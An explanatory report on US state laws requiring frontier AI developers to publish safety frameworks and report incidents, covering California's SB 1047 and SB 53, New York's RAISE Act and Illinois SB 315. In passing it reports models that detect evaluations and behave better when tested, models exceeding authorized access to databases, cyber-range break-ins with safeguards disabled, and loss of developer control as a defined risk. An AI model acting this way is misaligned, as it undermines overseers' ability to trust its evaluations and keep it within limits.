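# State laws requiring safety testing and reporting for advanced AI, and their relation to US federal policy

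## What are state AI testing mandates, and why do they exist?

State AI testing mandates are US state laws that require the companies behind the most powerful AI models to explain how they check those models for catastrophic dangers. Three states have enacted one. California was first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

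The three laws mostly require documents: plans to publish, reports to file and, in Illinois, a yearly outside audit. They don't list tests that a model must pass, so "testing mandate" is a loose label. Lawmakers chose this approach partly because of what a safety test is and who can run one.

### What a safety test is, and who holds the results

In a safety test, testers try to find out what harm a model could do or help someone do. They pick a dangerous task, give the model the tools to attempt it, and record how far it gets.

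Hacking is the plainest example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "cyber ranges" it builds, which it describes as simulated networks of machines, services and security holes. The model starts with a foothold in the network and tries to complete the attack without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range imitating a small, weakly defended company. It then built harder ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range in every completed run, although it had stronger security controls and its builders had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

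The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs show what the models can do, which is more than the public could get from the released product. AISI has cautioned that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network.

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon stop well short of making one. One method is to compare the model with human specialists. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) report in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study Newsom requested, that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one such comparison. A high score does not settle how dangerous the model is. They argue that what matters is the marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do with older technology such as a search engine.

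Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the model, which has access before anyone else, can turn off the model's safeguards, and decides which outsiders get early access. Much of what Bommasani and colleagues could report about weapons and hacking came from the companies' own documents. OpenAI rated its risk level "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

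At the time, no state law required the companies to publish any of this. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which reviews AI bills in California's lower house, quoted the phrase that year in its analysis of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed.

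Outsiders might want more than a company's own assurances for two further reasons. Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco and oil industries, where companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding policy, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers. They also cite new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, a reassuring score may understate the danger, so readers need to know how the developer obtained it.

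### The terms the laws use

California's legislators wrote the definitions that the other two states largely adopted. SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with general-purpose output, that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

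A FLOP here is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to perform that many. The count includes both the original training run and later rounds of training. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

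Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
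- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

These statutes exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what already exists. The statutes also do not cover many common concerns about AI, including biased hiring software, lost jobs and faked images, though states address some of these in other laws.

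Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt with a ceiling, a national rule that bars stricter state rules, or set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed.

### Four things a law can demand

A legislature worried about dangerous models can ask for quite different things, and public debate often runs them together under the word "testing". It can require a developer to:

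1. run a test, whether or not anyone outside the company sees the result;
2. publish how it tests, so that customers, researchers and rivals can judge the method;
3. send results to a government agency, which may keep them confidential;
4. meet a standard before release, so that a model that fails stays off the market.

The enacted state laws mostly require developers to publish information and report to an agency. In California, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarize its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents to Cal OES. New York and Illinois also require published protocols and incident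 reports, according to KPMG's comparison of the three statutes, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

SB 53 indirectly requires large developers to run tests. Each must "write, implement, comply with" its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to testing for bioweapons assistance, it has to run that test, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. But the company chooses both the test and the score that counts as concerning.

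None of the three laws sets a safety standard for release. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a developer whose tests revealed a serious danger could report the finding accurately and release the model anyway, unless its own framework ruled that out.

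Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the California and New York approach, in which developers assess and disclose, with that of Illinois, which adds independent verification. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the framework requirements. The audit checks the company's conduct, so a model could still be dangerous even if its developer passed.

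AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The point about timing is fair, since a test written into statute in 2024 would have had little bearing on the network break-ins of December 2026. But the argument depends on the disclosures having some content, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* leaves open whether the reports will be informative or drift toward boilerplate.

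### Why the states acted

States can pass these laws without permission from Congress because they kept a general authority under the Constitution to protect public health and safety, which lawyers call the police power. LSU Law Center's *The Police Power* traces it to colonial rules against polluting tanneries and the sale of bad food, and to quarantines for contagious diseases. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. But the federal government also regulates health and safety, and a valid federal law can displace a state one. When Newsom signed SB 53, Congress had passed no comparable law on catastrophic AI risk, and federal testing of new models relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Shortly afterward, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that SB 53 "fills a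 void Congress has left open".

California's choice also had unusual influence because most of the major AI companies operate there, and Brookings considers them unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. Three large states now have similar requirements, which KPMG suggests could become a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal one.

The main events so far are these:

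- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks a group of experts for advice.
- June 17, 2025: The experts publish *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
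- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments to follow.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 20, 2026: The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary program for federal testing of new models before release.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 in Illinois.
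- September 9, 2026: Newsom signs two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent auditing of AI systems.

### The case for and the case against

The case for the laws starts from a problem researchers call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in useless rules, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, at a time when models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. California's legislators gave a more practical reason in SB 53's opening findings, which say that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

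The main objection is that rules differ from state to state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. Even these three closely related statutes differ, since a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The White House argues that such differences, and state rules it considers onerous, may hold back innovation. Other critics cited by Brookings fear that fixed thresholds will tempt companies to stay just below them.

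## What did California reject in 2024 and accept in 2025?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have barred companies from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they judge that risk. Much of the later debate over state AI laws is about the requirements in SB 1047 that SB 53 left out.

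### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to a company that trained such a model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Like SB 53 after it, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

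Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

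The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. A company that posted its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download did not need a way to switch off copies on other people's computers.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

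Under SB 1047, no state official would have approved models in advance. The developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could then have challenged that decision in court. The court would have judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of rivals, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company could therefore have lost even if it had fully followed a weak protocol, whereas under SB 53 a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has generally complied.

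From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing the harms the model could cause and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

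The main penalty would have depended on the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of that cost, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. A developer whose only violation was publishing a document late would not have faced the percentage penalty.

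### How the Frontier Model Division disappeared

Early versions of the bill gave the state a larger role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an April analysis, describes a new Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. Developers would certify their compliance each year, and the division would review the certifications. Under the California Legislature's April text, the division would also publish a summary of its findings. A developer that lied in a certification would risk prosecution for perjury.

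Wiener removed the division on August 15, 2024. Under his amendments, the yearly statements would go to the attorney general, and civil penalties replaced the perjury provision. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier drafts. Supporters said little had changed in practice, because the attorney general had always been responsible for enforcing the bill.

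The amended bill still created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a hostile commentary, called this the old division under a new name, which is about half right. The nine-member board would have approved the state's rules on which models were covered and how auditors worked, so California would still have had a specialist AI regulator of sorts. But the board would not have had to read and check what each company filed, which had been the division's central task.

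The amendments made the bill's audit requirements stricter. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the division's guidance for auditors had been optional, but the new rules would be binding. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important would face civil penalties.

### Who supported the bill, and who opposed it

The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition had grown over the summer, although Wiener's amendments had mostly narrowed the bill.

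Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined current and former employees of leading AI companies in an open letter to Newsom. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could feasibly test for them. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

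Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Meta led the industry's opposition to the bill. Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also opposed it, as did prominent researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. LeCun had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Some opponents objected to the bill's whole design. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish people who use a general-purpose tool to do harm, not the tool's maker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a dangerous system exists, nobody can enforce limits on how people use it.

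The answer depends on the harm and on how the company releases the model. Prosecution can deter ordinary fraud, but it comes too late for the victims of a biological attack. A company can watch for misuse and block it when the model runs on its own servers, but mostly can't once it lets people download the weights.

Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on August 15 to oppose the bill, an unusual step for members of Congress to take over state legislation. Zoe Lofgren led the group, which included Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, according to House Science Committee Democrats. ArcaMax's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quotes their statement that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also thought the bill focused too much on extreme misuse and hypothetical dangers. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking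 Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren also argued that the federal government should handle the issue and that Congress was already "moving on AI governance".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising for members of a gridlocked Congress to obstruct a state that was acting. A year later, Congress had still passed no law requiring safety testing and reporting for advanced AI, which supports Gandhi's point.

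The members' objection that testing methods were immature was stronger. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that later became CAISI, but the institute was still developing that guidance. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, with few settled ways to prove they had done so. A court could have compared a developer's protocols with its rivals' protocols, but this would have helped only if the rivals' methods were sound.

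### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with people who saw no role for the state in addressing risks that involve national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

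Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He argued that it could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". The bill also did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so in his view it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted any rules to be based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and how their capabilities were likely to develop.

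He also warned about curtailing innovation in a state he described as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown duty or the penalties. Wiener responded that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

### Is a model's size a poor measure of its danger?

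Newsom was right that a model's training cost does not always reflect how dangerous it is. A small model trained on biological data could, in principle, contain more knowledge about pathogens than a much larger chatbot. The experts he later appointed cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models.

Supporters replied that this did not justify a veto. California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* argues that no bill can anticipate every future risk, so California should have passed this one and widened it later. The reply is strong, because the veto left large models unregulated and did nothing to regulate the small ones that SB 1047 would have missed. Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill would give the public a false sense of security, but his message offers no evidence for this.

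Widening the bill would have been harder than supporters implied, though. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law. But the bill itself set the $100 million minimum cost, which would have risen with inflation, so the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that cost less.

Newsom also complained that the bill burdened harmless uses of large models. West Hawaii Today reported that Wiener usually defended the bill by saying its cost thresholds would exempt most smaller startups. That addresses the burden on small companies, but not Newsom's complaint about how people use large models.

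Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general chatbot that other people ask for recipes. The danger comes from what the model can do, so a law based only on where companies deploy the model would miss it. Newsom's preferred criteria suit a hiring tool or a medical system, where the harm comes from a bad decision in a sensitive setting.

His own experts took a middle position, concluding that thresholds based on training compute, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. SB 1047 used its threshold partly in that way, because its ban on release depended on the risk that remained after testing. But developers whose models crossed the threshold would also have had to undergo yearly audits and submit signed statements, even if the tests found nothing alarming.

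SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and tied its heaviest duties to a developer's revenue, although the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same complaint, citing DeepSeek, in a joint letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis. Newsom signed the bill anyway, accepting a more pronounced version of the flaw he had named in 2024. The best explanation is probably that a crude threshold matters less when a company that crosses it mostly has to publish documents.

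### The working group and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The working group's guiding principle was "trust but verify". The state relies on developers to disclose how they assess and limit risk, because they know the most about their own models, and makes sure that others can check those disclosures. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group's reasoning at length.

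The group argued that disclosure alone falls short because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and no developer fully understands a technology this new. Outside evaluators can find what the developer has missed because there are more of them, they have more varied backgrounds, and they have no commercial ties to the company. Publishing verified results might also push companies to compete on safety, since anyone could see which ones were neglecting it.

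The group wanted developers to report harmful incidents and users to be able to do so voluntarily. It also suggested wider protection for whistleblowers. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal, and laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking would not help an employee who reports such a release.

People who commented on a draft in March 2025 doubted that outside evaluation was ready. They said the field was immature, evaluations had no agreed standards, and evaluators struggled to get access to models. Legislators had to decide whether to wait for an auditing industry or create demand for one.

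### How SB 53 changed in the legislature

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that was also in SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. After the working group reported, Wiener added requirements for published safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports.

The Assembly committee then strengthened the bill in July. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits from 2030, which gave the auditing industry about four years to grow. In its analysis that month, the committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Developers would also have had to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, tell the state when a model first crossed one, and say whether they could shut their models down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not have required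 them to be able to shut their models down.

At that stage, incident reports went to the attorney general within 15 days. The committee questioned whether the attorney general could respond quickly to an emergency, such as the discovery that a model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. Wiener agreed to add a 24-hour notice to law enforcement or another suitable authority when lives were at imminent risk. By September, the 15-day reports went to Cal OES instead. The attorney general kept the power to sue and still received whistleblower reports, but developers no longer filed incident reports directly with the office that could sue them.

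Other amendments in the weeks before the final votes cut the bill back. The committee's September analysis says their purpose was to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The main cuts were these:

- The audits disappeared, as did the duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its models down.
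- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, although smaller frontier developers kept some lighter duties.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the law's coverage by regulation.
- The theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it led to death or injury.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, including the outside specialists whom developers hire to test models.
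- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. They would send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

The trade groups still called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations before any penalty. SB 53's fine is far smaller than SB 1047's, but it can apply even if no one is harmed.

Anthropic now fully supported the bill. It told legislators that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." In July, the committee had read the same principle as a reason to require audits. The working group's wording favors the committee's reading, since the group called third-party risk assessment "essential" and said transparency was not sufficient by itself. The enacted law provides some verification through whistleblowers, incident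 reports and lawsuits over false statements, but it does not require an independent expert to examine a developer's claims.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. Illinois has since adopted outside audits, and California legislators returned to some of SB 1047's other ideas in 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, plus $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Survived, with a different money test |
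| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster | Same | Survived |
| Written safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer describes its own approach and must follow it | Weakened |
| Testing before release | Required, with records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Developer summarizes the assessments its own framework calls for | Weakened |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of harm | To Cal OES within 15 days; three of the four categories require actual harm | Weakened |
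| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updating the thresholds | State agency, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends and the legislature decides | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
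| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Yearly compliance statement signed by an executive | Required | None | Dropped |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |

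## Which developers and models are covered?

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Their laws cover companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations, and place the heaviest duties on those whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois statute closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Much of the wording is identical, and the differences matter mainly to universities, companies that modify other people's models, and developers based elsewhere.

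### The definitions

All three laws use the term "foundation model" to define which models they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* each require such a model to be designed "for generality of output". A model trained only on protein sequences would therefore probably not be covered, however much computing power was used to train it.

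The computing threshold for a frontier model is older than the three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which in 2023 required developers of models that large to report to the federal government. SB 1047 added a $100 million cost test, and the RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it in December 2025, also measured computing cost. National Law Review reports that Hochul got legislators to replace New York's cost test with the $500 million revenue threshold, to match California.

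The states differ slightly on who counts as a frontier developer. California and New York specify that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold. This matters to a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and trains it further. If the original developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the second company adds 10^24, the second company has used only about 1 percent of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer in those states. Illinois omits those words. Its definition refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the specifications include the original training run. The sensible reading is still that only a company's own computing counts, but the Illinois wording makes that less certain.

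Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California and Illinois definitions exclude them too. SB 1047, by contrast, also put duties on computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

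The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A small lab inside a conglomerate therefore counts as large if their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, even if none of it comes from AI. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count.

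All three states define catastrophic risk the same way. Each statute excludes risks from information that is already public and from the federal government's lawful activities. Each also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The amount of computing, rather than this definition, determines which models the laws cover, so the developer of a frontier model has duties even if the model has no dangerous abilities. The definition specifies which dangers the developer has to look for. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider version that refers to foundation models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer is also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models. Illinois limits the equivalent protection to frontier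 models.

New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exception, and the Illinois act doesn't either.

| Point of difference | California | New York | Illinois |
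|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computing counts | What the person has used or intends to use | Same | Less explicit |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at New York institutions; Empire AI | None |
| Government bodies | Act does not define "person" | "Person" means nongovernmental | Same as New York |
| Sharing a model with outsiders without "deploying" it | Mainly for development or evaluation | Same | Mainly for research, development or evaluation |
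| Territorial wording | None | Limits the whole act | Appears only in the registration rule |
| Public list of registered large developers | No | Yes | Yes |

### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Engineers use 6 × parameters × tokens as a rule of thumb for estimating training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate counts only the parameters each token uses, called "active" parameters.

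Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then over the threshold if later training counts.

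In all three states, the computing power counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." by the developer. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages, and the computing power used to train an old model also counts toward the total for a new version built on it.

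When the duties begin may depend on the developer's plans. If the company in the example intended both stages from the start, California and New York treat it as a frontier developer from the first day of training. If it planned only the first stage, it becomes one when it decides to add the second and starts work on it.

The rule of thumb is less exact than the statutory threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate huge numbers of trial answers, and the formula does not easily account for those operations. The statutes also don't specify whether to count abandoned training runs or the computing that another model used to write the training data. For a developer at 9 × 10^25 operations, how these are counted could determine whether the law applies.

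### Duties below the $500 million line

A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois forbid it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers. The developer doesn't have to write a frontier AI framework or summarize its risk assessments.

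But each act's main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that failed to report a serious incident would break the law but would not risk the fine of up to $1 million that a large developer would face. All three acts leave other legal duties in place, so an attorney general might try to sue the startup under a general law against unfair business practices. In California, employees can also sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

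None of the laws exempts startups by name, but most startups can't afford to train a model large enough to be covered. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job. If it rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Newer chips lower that cost, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time.

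### Which companies are probably covered

The statutes describe the developers they cover rather than naming them. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found no company or product named in New York's law or in the state's November announcement that registration had opened. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the developers Illinois intended to cover.

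*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a longer list of candidates. It lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies as of December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This is only a rough guide, because a company can publish a policy without having trained a model above 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to meet both tests. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on what they have trained. Magic and Cohere are startups and could fail either test.

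Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer is over the compute threshold, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used in training and the transparency reports don't have to include it. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have registered, while California has no registration. The lists will show which companies accept that the law applies to them, but will omit any company that wrongly thinks it is under the threshold.

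### Developers in other states and abroad

SB 53 has no clause limiting it to California, so read literally, it applies to anyone who trains a frontier model anywhere. A legal alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes the law as applying to developers that train frontier models in California, but those words aren't in the statute. A court would probably want some connection to California before enforcing the law, and the US Constitution also sets limits.

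New York's RAISE Act covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or runs it at least partly in the state. The developer can be based elsewhere. A Texas company that sells access to customers in Manhattan, for example, is deploying its model in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this requirement could help the state defend the act against a constitutional challenge.

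From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with Illinois before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. The law's sections on frameworks and incident reports contain no such geographic limit.

None of the three laws exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under all three, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, which includes posting the weights online. New York's clause may apply more broadly, because if a bank in Albany runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, the model is operating in New York even if its developer has never done business there.

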